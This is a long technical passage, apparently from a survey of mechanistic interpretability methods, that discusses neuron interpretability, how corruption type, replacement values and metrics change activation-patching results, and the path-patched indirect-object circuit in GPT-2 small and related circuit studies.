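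Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. They read each neuron's output with the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

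Chris Potts of Stanford University criticised Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the field set out to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. Neurons that look simple on ordinary text may be less simple in those situations.

The most detailed objection concerns how many neurons a model needs. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied a model that divides its MLP layers into "experts" and sends each token to only a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models.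 To stay within it, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

This is compatible with the 200 neurons Arora and colleagues found for verb agreement, because inneratom-ai counted the neurons a model needs to predict text in general, while Arora and colleagues counted those that matter for one choice between two words. Each neuron can still be easy to understand when many are active, but the large number undermines any hope that understandable neurons will make a whole model easy to read. inneratom-ai also found that in two models with experts, much of the apparent tidiness came from how the model sorts tokens before they reach the neurons, though they had not yet run that check on Goodfire's model.

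Some of the disagreement may be about different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to overlap in the residual stream, where space is scarcer, but not in MLP neurons. That would fit the result that circuits made of MLP activations are much smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. Turner and colleagues (August 2026) still treat MLP neurons as polysemantic.

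### What a large effect supports

The experiment on L23/N8079 is good evidence that the neuron's activation favours naming the capital over naming the state on questions of this form. It is not evidence that the neuron stores the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, because the neuron adds the same vector whichever state the question is about and so can't by itself select the right capital for 50 different questions. Other neurons may also have this function, since three others in its group have descriptions about capitals.

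A large effect can easily lead to the wrong label. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that raises the logit for "John" both when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it asks about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. A researcher who tested only the first prompt might call it a neuron for biblical authors. The two cases share the word the neuron promotes, but its automatic description doesn't mention John because it covers only what makes the neuron active.

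One way to test a description of a neuron is to patch in the activations it predicts. Tigges and colleagues had a language model read a description of a neuron and estimate the neuron's activation on each token. They then removed the neuron and substituted the estimates. Where the neuron was strongly active, the estimates undid 73% of the recoverable damage. This test is stricter than showing that the neuron matters, because a wrong description would produce wrong values and undo little of the damage.

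Even a correct label doesn't explain what makes a neuron active. In *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, Knittel and Pfister (2026) measured a neuron's activation instead of the model's answer. They kept a small set of earlier neurons and attention outputs and replaced the rest with averages. In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, small sets kept the activation close to its original value. This suggests that researchers can often trace a neuron with a large effect back to a manageable number of inputs.

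However, single neurons that can flip an answer may be unusual. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of the neurons involved represent something related to that fact. A search for large individual effects would miss most of these neurons.

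## How the choice of prompts, replacement values and metric changes the measured effect

The same component can have a large patching effect in one experiment and almost none in another, depending on how the researcher corrupts the prompt, what they replace an activation with and how they score the output. The best-studied example is the search for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, recalls facts.

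### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of denoising they called causal tracing. It needs only one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. They then restored clean activations one place at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

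Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27% by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. To compare MLP and attention layers, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of one type at a time. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

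*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) concludes that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject while processing its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. Editing facts in those layers also worked, although *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between where tracing locates facts and where editing works.

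The pattern also appeared with several other kinds of noise, but when the noise was a third as strong, the total effect was too small to trace. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used the original noise level and found the early MLP site again in four models, so the result is repeatable as long as the corruption is noise.

### Noise and token swaps

Zhang and Nanda compared corrupting a prompt with noise to swapping in a different subject. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts of equal length, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", and took the replacement subject from the other prompt in the pair. They then restored windows of MLP layers at the subject's last token. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL with noise, but the peak nearly disappeared with swaps. The highest value was 2 to 5 times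 greater with noise, depending on the window size.

Part of this gap may be harmless, because a swap between two landmarks preserves what they have in common, including that each is a place in some city. Noise can destroy that too, which leaves more for a clean activation to restore. But noise does not always give the sharper peak. When GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, did addition and subtraction, swaps concentrated the effect up to 4 times more strongly than noise did, and for multiplication the two corruptions gave nearly the same result. So no simple correction factor would convert between swap results and noise results.

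Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in sentences like the one about Mary and John, either by changing it to "Mary" or by adding noise. They patched each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Wang and colleagues had earlier identified three Name Mover heads (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0), which raise the logit of the name they attend to, and two Negative Name Movers (L10H7 and L11H10), which lower it. One of Zhang and Nanda's metrics was KL divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution is from that of the clean run.

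| Corruption | Metric | Name Movers detected | Negative Name Movers detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Logit difference | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Swap | Probability | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Swap | KL divergence | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Noise | Probability | 0 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 0 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

No combination found more than one of the heads that write the answer. The one it found was always L9H9.

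Noise also gave one result with the wrong sign. On clean prompts, head L0H10 attends from the second "John" to the first and signals the repetition, which helps the model. With noise as the corruption and either probability or KL divergence as the metric, the head appeared to hurt the model. L0H10 is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embeddings directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

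Noise also disrupted later heads. On clean prompts, the Name Movers gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. After a swap, they attended to the new right name in much the same way. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. When Zhang and Nanda restored the S-Inhibition heads, which steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name, they recovered 104% of the lost logit difference after a swap but only 49% after noise.

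A likely reason is that such noisy embeddings never occurred in training, so the noise disrupts later components as well as removing the name. A component can then have a small measured effect because the noise has disrupted another component downstream of it. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory, but they recommend swaps wherever suitable pairs exist.

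### Restoring several layers at once

Restoring ten layers together also makes the peak larger. Zhang and Nanda restored a window of MLP layers together, then compared the effect with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original experiment, the window's peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the summed peak for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. Patching single layers gave only a weak peak.

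Restoring a window of adjacent MLP layers may have a larger effect than restoring a single layer for two reasons. When we restore one layer, the next MLP layer still receives a partly corrupted residual stream and adds a corrupted output of its own, whereas restoring a window replaces that output too. Several layers may also complete a step together that none of them can do alone.

Measuring the effect in probability is a third reason why restoring a window of layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of restoring each layer alone. Suppose the right answer starts at 8% and restoring each of five layers raises its logit by 1. Restoring one layer raises the probability to about 19%, a gain of 11 points, so the five separate gains total 56 points. Restoring all five together raises it to about 93%, a gain of 85 points, even though the layers do not interact. This can't be the whole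 explanation, because the effect of restoring a window typically exceeds the sum by at least 20% across the metrics Zhang and Nanda tried.

Patching a window of adjacent layers together also makes it harder to tell which layer matters. With a window of five, a peak at layer 16 is the joint effect of patching layers 14 to 18, so it doesn't show that layer 16 matters by itself.

### One change in logits, four metrics

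Suppose that only two answers are possible and that a patch raises the right one's logit by 2. The measured effect depends on the metric and on where the model started:

| Logit difference | Change in logit difference | Change in log probability | Change in probability | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | +2 | +1.98 | +1.6 points | Stays wrong |
| −1 to 1 | +2 | +1.00 | +46.2 points | Becomes right |
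| 4 to 6 | +2 | +0.02 | +1.6 points | Stays right |

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit difference for exploratory patching because the logits are a nearly linear function of the residual stream, so a component that always adds the same vector gets about the same score in every case. Probability gives higher scores to components that act when the model is undecided. Log probability levels off once the model assigns the right answer a high probability. Accuracy credits only the component that moves the right answer into first place, even if many others contributed as much. Heimersheim and Nanda consider accuracy better suited to confirmatory patching, which tests whether a proposed circuit gets the answer right.

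The metric can also change where in the prompt the effect appears. Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects at the subject's last token and divided them by the effects at its middle tokens. With swaps, the ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect on logit difference. Because Meng and colleagues measured probability, this weakens the claim that recall happens mainly at the last token. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses the logit difference between the true answer and a false one, such as Virginia and Milan for the location of a Virginia road.

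Probability can also miss components that make the right answer less likely. In the swap experiment, the original right name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run. Since a probability can't fall below zero, no patch could have an average effect lower than −0.03, and the cutoff for detection was −0.027. L11H10 scored −0.022, so probability missed it, but logit difference found it. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005, and probability missed both Negative Name Movers, while logit difference still found them.

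A head that raises the logits of all names equally has no effect on logit difference. This is often useful because it keeps general name-predicting heads out of a circuit for choosing between names. A more serious problem is that a patch that damages the computation can appear to partly restore it. Suppose the corrupted run gives John a logit of 10 and Mary 6, and the clean run gives the reverse. A patch that damages the computation and leaves both at 5 moves the difference (Mary minus John) from −4 to 0, for a scaled effect of 0.5, even though the model has recovered nothing about Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately.

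### Which property each corruption traces

Even among well-formed swaps, the choice of words determines what patching can detect. The table adapts Heimersheim and Nanda's list to the original sentence, in which Mary and John went to the store and John gave a drink to someone.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | Right answer | What the patch traces |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | John | Which name is the answer, and its position |
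| John and Mary … Mary | John | Which name is the answer, with its position fixed |
| John and Mary … John | Mary | The position of the answer, with the name fixed |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | Alice | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| Mary and John … Alice | None | The fact that one name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | Nearly everything specific to the names |

In the third row, the answer is Mary on both prompts, so the denominator of the scaled effect is nearly zero and the researcher has to look at the raw change instead.

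The choice of which names to replace also explains most of the failures to detect Name Movers. Zhang and Nanda repeated their experiment with random names in place of the opening "Mary" and "John", leaving the second "John" unchanged. Five of the six combinations of corruption and metric detected all three Name Movers. None detected the S-Inhibition heads, which had been among the clearest results before.

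When only the second "John" changes, both names are still in the opening clause. Restoring an S-Inhibition head can redirect the attention of several Name Movers to "Mary", so it has a large effect, while each Name Mover accounts for only part of the answer. When the opening names change, "Mary" is no longer in the prompt, so redirecting attention can't recover the name, but a Name Mover's saved output already contains it. Neither experiment alone would have found both groups of heads.

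*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) treats the corrupted prompt as essentially defining the task. For multiple-choice questions, it uses one set of prompts that changes the letter of the right option and another that changes its content.

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to avoid having to choose corrupted prompts. They rank components by what the model's gradients have in common across paraphrases of a prompt. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, their ranking did about as well as methods that use matched pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. However, they compute the gradients from a score that already contrasts a right answer with a wrong one, and they tested the ranking by patching between clean and corrupted prompts.

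### Zero, average, resampled and optimal values

Ablation needs a replacement value but no matched prompt. Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage on average over the dataset. They find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the component's average.

To see how the methods differ, suppose a component outputs 9 on half of all inputs and 11 on the other half, and we measure damage as the average squared change in a later component's output.

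| What the later component computes | Zero | Average (10) | Resampled (9 or 11) | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value itself | 101 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Its distance from 10 | 81 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the later component computes 1 for both 9 and 11, so ablating the earlier component should do no damage. Replacing its output with the average still does some, because the earlier component never outputs 10. In the first row, resampling does twice as much damage as using the average, because it sometimes inserts the value for the wrong input.

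Li and Janson prove that no method that chooses its replacement value independently of the input can do less damage than the optimal constant. The damage from such a method is a weighted average of the damage from different constants, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best one. They conclude that any extra damage from zero, average or resampled values comes from spoofing, since the optimal constant removes just as much information about the input.

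The extra damage was large for heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small on sentences of the Mary and John type. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as using the average. The choice of replacement value also changed the order of the components. The order found by replacing activations with their values on matched prompts had a rank correlation of 0.907 with the order from optimal ablation, 0.825 with the order from the average and 0.590 with the order from zero.

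Li and Janson also repeated causal tracing with a trained constant in place of the noisy subject. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token of the prompt recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas the peak with noise was 20.2%. In windows centred on layers 15 to 23, where attention seemed to matter little, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Noise therefore made the differences between attention layers smaller, although it had produced a sharper MLP peak than swaps did.

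The main objection to optimal ablation is that a value chosen to minimise damage might activate a route the model doesn't normally use, making the component look less important than it is. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think it unlikely for complex tasks. A component that always carries strong, exact information may also have no harmless constant replacement.

The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the drops in performance caused by each method. The correlation between them was 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the five models, average activations were close to zero, so the two methods inserted almost the same value. In GPT-2, the averages were often far from zero. Because so much circuit research uses GPT-2, warnings about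 zero ablation in that research may be too strong for some newer models.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating five selected heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered performance on school mathematics problems by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages, a difference well within the variation between samples. *Beyond Importance* (2026) reports that the first MLP layer in GPT-2 small ranked highest for factual recall with swapped, zero and average values, though the size of the effects differed.

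Zero and mean ablation can still give different results for a component that supplies a constant, like the support neuron in the product s × a. Zero ablation removes the constant, while mean ablation removes only a head's deviation from its average, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) notes. The choice also affects circuit size. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that maintaining performance required keeping more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

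### When an effect counts as large

The researcher also has to decide which measured effects are large. With Zhang and Nanda's cutoff of two standard deviations, whether one head passes depends on the effects of all the others. Suppose three of 144 heads have an effect of 0.1 and the rest have none. The cutoff is then about 0.03, and all three pass. If four of the other heads had an effect of 0.5, the cutoff would rise to about 0.18, and the same three heads would fail. Something like this may be part of why the Name Movers were missed when the S-Inhibition heads had large effects. The cutoff can also select too many heads. If the effects followed a normal distribution, six or seven of 144 heads would pass even if none of them was special.

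Standard deviations are particularly unreliable when a few extreme values dominate. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports an example with classifier scores rather than patching effects. Each head's cutoff was the average plus two standard deviations of its scores when the labels were shuffled. In one Qwen model, the best head scored 0.840, below its cutoff of 0.924. Yet twelve heads scored above a cutoff of 0.821 that should have been stricter, since it was based on the best score that any head reached with shuffled labels.

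Taking the top k components avoids standard deviations but assumes that there are k components worth finding. In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) studied how Qwen3-14B, which has 1,600 attention heads, assigns diagnosis codes to hospital records. As a control, Saha Roy measured the heads' effects at positions in ordinary prose where the model was not choosing a code. Even there, 309 heads had significant positive effects and 282 had significant negative effects under a standard test. Many heads affect the output almost everywhere, so Saha Roy subtracted each head's effect at the control positions before ranking the heads.

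Even then, the number of heads to keep was a matter of choice, because the results showed no obvious cutoff. For the first letter of a code, patching the top 8 heads into another patient's record restored 67% of the model's preference, the top 40 restored 86% and the top 100 restored 96%. Large sets were also hard to judge by ablation, since ablating the top 100 heads removed 160% of the preference, enough to reverse it, and ablating the bottom 100 removed almost as much (157%). Patching did distinguish the two sets, because patching the bottom 100 moved the preference in the wrong direction.

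Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, add a second cutoff. They take the highest-scoring components for each prompt, such as the top 10%, and keep those that recur in a large enough share of prompts. With one of their scoring methods, components that recurred in at least 85% of prompts made up 60.8% of the average prompt's circuit, while those that recurred in every prompt made up 38.5%. A strict cutoff suits a claim about what the model always uses, but it excludes components that matter for only some versions of the task. To check that the selected components matter more than others, they compare the effect of ablating them with that of ablating a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLP layers.

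A fixed threshold, such as a scaled effect of 0.1, does not depend on the effects of other components, and it can leave the circuit empty if no component passes. Using one assumes that an effect of a given size means the same thing in every experiment. If components pass when ablating them does more than a fixed amount of damage, many more would pass under zero ablation than under optimal ablation. With a threshold of 5 percentage points of probability, the patch that adds 2 to the right answer's logit would pass if the model started out nearly undecided, but fail if it started out confident in either answer.

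## Tracing a circuit back from the output: indirect objects in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit behind the Mary and John sentence backwards from the logits. They first searched for the attention heads that affect the logits directly, then for the heads that affect those heads, and so on towards the start of the model. The circuit they found has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and their search has become the standard worked example in circuit research.

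At each step, patching identified the heads that mattered, and separate tests of their attention patterns and weights suggested what they did. These tests are needed because path patching only identifies important heads, as *The Same But Different* (2024) points out.

### The reference prompts

The sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of 49%, and its average logit difference of 3.56 is the baseline for the patches below.

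For each sentence, Wang and colleagues wrote a corrupted version with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name occurs twice, so there is no single right answer.

They also used these three-name sentences for ablation, replacing a head's output with its average over those from the same template. An average over the original sentences would still have contained the information that a name is repeated, because every original sentence repeats one.

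### Path patching

When we patch a head in the ordinary way, every later component can respond, so an early head may affect the logits through dozens of others. Path patching restricts the change to the connection between a sender and a receiver. For a head as the sender, it takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and save all activations.
2. Run it on the three-name sentence and save all activations.
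3. Run it on the original sentence again, but give the sender its output from the three-name sentence. Freeze every other head at its original output and let the MLP layers recompute. Save the input that the receiver would now get.
4. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the receiver's input to the saved value. Let everything after the receiver respond normally, and measure the logit difference.

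Freezing the other heads in step 3 isolates the direct effect. Suppose head A outputs 1 on the original sentence and 0 on the three-name sentence, a later head B copies A's output, and the logit difference is 2A + B. On the original sentence, the logit difference is 3.

| What we patch | A as read by the logits | B | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A, everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
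| Only the path from A to the logits | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the path from A to B | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Because the MLP layers recompute in step 3, an effect that passes through an MLP but no other head still counts as direct.

The receiver can also be just the query, key or value input to a head. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each available position, then moves value vectors from the positions it attends to. Patching the path into its queries or keys therefore tests what determines where the head attends, and patching the path into its values tests what information it moves.

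Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from pairs of components to any set of complete paths through a network. In their example, a two-layer network computes f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x. The input x appears four times, once for each path, so they give each path its own copy:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test the claim that the path through both layers is unimportant, we put the corrupted input in x₃ and the original input everywhere else. If the claim is right, the output should stay the same.

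They used this to test a well-known account of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "Nathan" appeared earlier in a text and the current token is "N", an induction head finds the token that followed the earlier "N" and predicts it. It can do this because a previous-token head has already marked each position with the token before it. In a small two-layer model, the paths in this account explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding more paths, including some that carry several recent tokens instead of one, raised this to 73.5%. One of the heads also seemed to repeat earlier tokens whether or not they were part of a repeated sequence, so the label "induction head" described only part of what it did.

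### Heads that write the answer

Wang and colleagues found these groups by path patching.

| Group | Heads | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Name Movers | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Logits |
| Negative Name Movers | L10H7, L11H10 | Logits |
| S-Inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Queries of the Name Movers |
| Duplicate-token heads | L0H1, L3H0 | Values of the S-Inhibition heads |
| Induction heads | L5H5, L6H9 | Values of the S-Inhibition heads |
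| Less clear duplicate-token and induction heads | L0H10, L5H8, L5H9 | Keys of the S-Inhibition heads |
| Previous-token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | Keys of the induction heads |

The other eight of the 26 are backup heads, which mostly take over when the Name Movers are ablated.

With the logits as the receiver, only a few late heads had a large effect. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 lowered the logit difference, and patching L10H7 or L11H10 raised it. This shows that the first three heads favour Mary over John and the other two do the opposite, but not how they do it. A head could favour Mary by copying "Mary" from the prompt or by suppressing "John".

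Three further tests supported copying:

- At the last word of the prompt, the three heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59.
- The more strongly they attended to a name, the more their output raised that name's logit (a correlation above 0.81).
- They had high copy scores. To compute these, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, just after the first MLP layer, and worked out from a head's weights what it would write if it attended only to that position. The copy score is how often the name was then among the five highest logits. It was above 95% for all three heads and below 20% for an average head.

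L10H7 and L11H10 also attend to names but write in the opposite direction. With the sign of their output reversed, their copy score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

### Heads that direct the Name Movers

The Name Movers copy whichever name they attend to, so the next step was to find what makes them attend to "Mary". Wang and colleagues patched paths into the heads' queries but not their keys, because the key at "Mary" can't contain information about which name is repeated. "Mary" comes before the second "John", and no position can use information from later positions.

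This identified the four S-Inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John). When Wang and colleagues patched all four paths together, the Name Movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". The S-Inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", so they could be passing on the name, its earlier position, or both.

Reversing the opening names ("John and Mary … John") can distinguish these, because it changes only the position. Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the S-Inhibition heads from such prompts into the original sentences, along with outputs from prompts that changed the repeated name. These were the resulting logit differences:

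| Repeated name | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Swapped with the other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position alone made the model prefer John. The results roughly fit 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where each variable is 1 for the original and −1 for the reverse, and name is 0 for a random name. So the heads carry both signals, but position has more than twice the effect. Putting more text before the sentence made no difference (3.57), which suggests that the signal is the distance between the two occurrences of "John" and not an absolute position.

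An experiment with a much smaller model suggests why the circuit needs separate heads to choose a name and to copy it. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), a model with one layer and one head learned to copy the names in the prompt but not to choose the right one, and gave each a probability of about 0.5.

### Heads that detect the repetition

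The S-Inhibition heads pass on the position of the first "John" without attending to that token, so earlier heads must have brought the information to the second "John". Path patching into the S-Inhibition heads' values identified four such heads. L0H1 and L3H0 attend from the second "John" to the first. L5H5 and L6H9 attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John", as induction heads would.

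If L5H5 and L6H9 are induction heads, they need previous-token heads to mark "went" as the word that follows "John". Patching paths into their keys at "went" identified L2H2 and L4H11, which do attend mainly to the previous token.

Wang and colleagues then tested the labels on text that had nothing to do with names. They repeated sequences of 100 random tokens and measured where every head in the model attended:

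- L0H1 and L3H0 were among the three heads that attended most strongly to the earlier copy of the current token.
- L5H5 and L6H9 were among the top five for attending to the token after the earlier copy.
- L2H2 and L4H11 were the top two for attending to the previous token.

These results are good evidence for the attention patterns, but they don't show what the heads contribute to the Mary and John sentence. To measure that, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with their outputs on sentences with a different position signal. This caused at least 88% of the drop they had seen when patching the S-Inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position caused less than 8% of that drop.

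The labels are less certain for the three heads that act through the S-Inhibition heads' keys. Their attention is more spread out, and L0H10 did not behave like a duplicate-token head on the random tokens. Wang and colleagues also did not investigate how induction heads, which normally help predict the next token, come to provide a position signal here.

The proposed algorithm relies on exactly one name being repeated, so repeating both should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

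### The missing MLP layers

The search covered only attention heads. In a separate check, ablating the first MLP layer reversed the sign of the logit difference, while ablating any other MLP layer alone had little effect. But ablating all the later MLP layers together lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

The 26 heads therefore cannot do the task without working MLP layers. The first MLP layer may mostly prepare the tokens for later components, and *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) treats its output as the model's effective embedding. The role of the other MLP layers is unclear. They could perform the same function as one another, or each could have a small effect that matters only in total.

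### Heads that lower the right answer's score

The Negative Name Movers reliably push against the right answer, which seems odd. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads hedge the model's predictions to avoid large losses when it is wrong.

McDougall and colleagues found a more specific explanation by studying L10H7 on ordinary web text. If earlier components predict a word that already appeared in the text, L10H7 attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again, and L10H7 suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely.

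When researchers removed everything L10H7 does except copy suppression, the head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. In the Mary and John sentence, the Name Movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so L10H7 lowers that name's score. Copy suppression usually improves the model's predictions, but here it works against the right answer. A negative patching effect on one task therefore doesn't mean that a head is harmful or malfunctioning.

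Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 small further on sentences of this type. The average logit difference rose to 26.83 after 100 passes through the data, but the Negative Name Movers became stronger instead of disappearing. Copy suppression may partly explain this, since the Negative Name Movers have more to suppress when the Name Movers predict the right name more strongly.

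A negative head can also help the model choose the right name. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found one in GPT-2 Medium that attends only to the second "John" and lowers the score of the wrong name. It had the largest direct effect of any head on the logit difference.

### The same heads in another task

Merullo and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 Medium uses the same circuit for a different task. The prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and includes a question about the colour of one of them. As with the names, the model has to copy the right one of several words in the prompt.

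They traced both circuits by path patching and kept the top 2% of heads at each stage. Of 32 heads, 25 (78%) were the same. The circuits differed mainly in how they direct the heads that copy the answer. For names, inhibition heads indicate which name to avoid. For colours, three other heads gather information about the object in the question and indicate which colour to copy. Blocking these three heads' attention to the question lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as guessing randomly among the three colours.

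The inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours and slightly hurt performance. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, or to 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads. The researchers had to supply the wrong colours, so this is not evidence that the model could have found them itself. The copying heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names, which is better evidence for a shared mechanism.

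Not all circuits overlap this much. Merullo and colleagues report essentially no overlap between the name circuit in GPT-2 small and an earlier circuit for choosing a larger number. *K-MSHC* (2025) also found little overlap between the strongest heads for different tasks in Gemma-9B.

Shared components can also do different things in each task. Li and Subramani found 17 components that appeared in the circuits for all six tasks they studied in Llama-3.2-3B. Fourteen were whole MLP layers, and two tasks can share a layer while relying on different features inside it. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that heads reused by different tasks often produce different outputs. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between which facts a head responds to and how its output affects later components, either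 of which may change with the task.

Conversely, heads that differ between two circuits can still be interchangeable. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, compared how CodeLlama-13B handles statements that an object is in a box and instructions to put one there. The two circuits used almost entirely different early heads to link objects to boxes, but these heads were the most interchangeable group when Tang and colleagues patched groups of heads from one circuit to the other.

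### Tracing circuits in other models

Researchers have found similar heads for the names task outside the GPT-2 family. In Pythia-160M, *Talking Heads* (2024) identified an inhibition head, L6H6, that acts on a name-copying head, L9H5. But whether a head gets a label such as Name Mover depends on the test used. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) required a copy score of only 10% for a Name Mover, far below the 95% in GPT-2 small. The paper acknowledges that such thresholds can be arbitrary, but applies the same one throughout training so that the results are comparable.

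Some searches start with attention patterns instead of patching. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) screened three models for heads that attend to names as Name Movers do. One head in Pythia 1B scored 19.9, while the best heads in the other two models scored 4.3 and 7.7. An attention pattern alone doesn't show that a head affects the answer, so these heads are only candidates until someone patches them.

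In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) identified a small set of components behind a 70-billion-parameter model's answers to multiple-choice questions. However, their explanation of the heads that choose the correct letter was only partly right when they replaced the usual answer labels with random ones.

Oh and Demberg (2026) tested a head's role more directly in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. In their prompts, box R holds a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy. The contents of R and S are then swapped, and the model has to name what is in R. Path patching and pruning left a circuit of 38 of the 672 heads in Gemma2-9B. With all other heads ablated, the model's answer was right 89% of the time, compared with 34% when random sets of 38 heads were kept instead.

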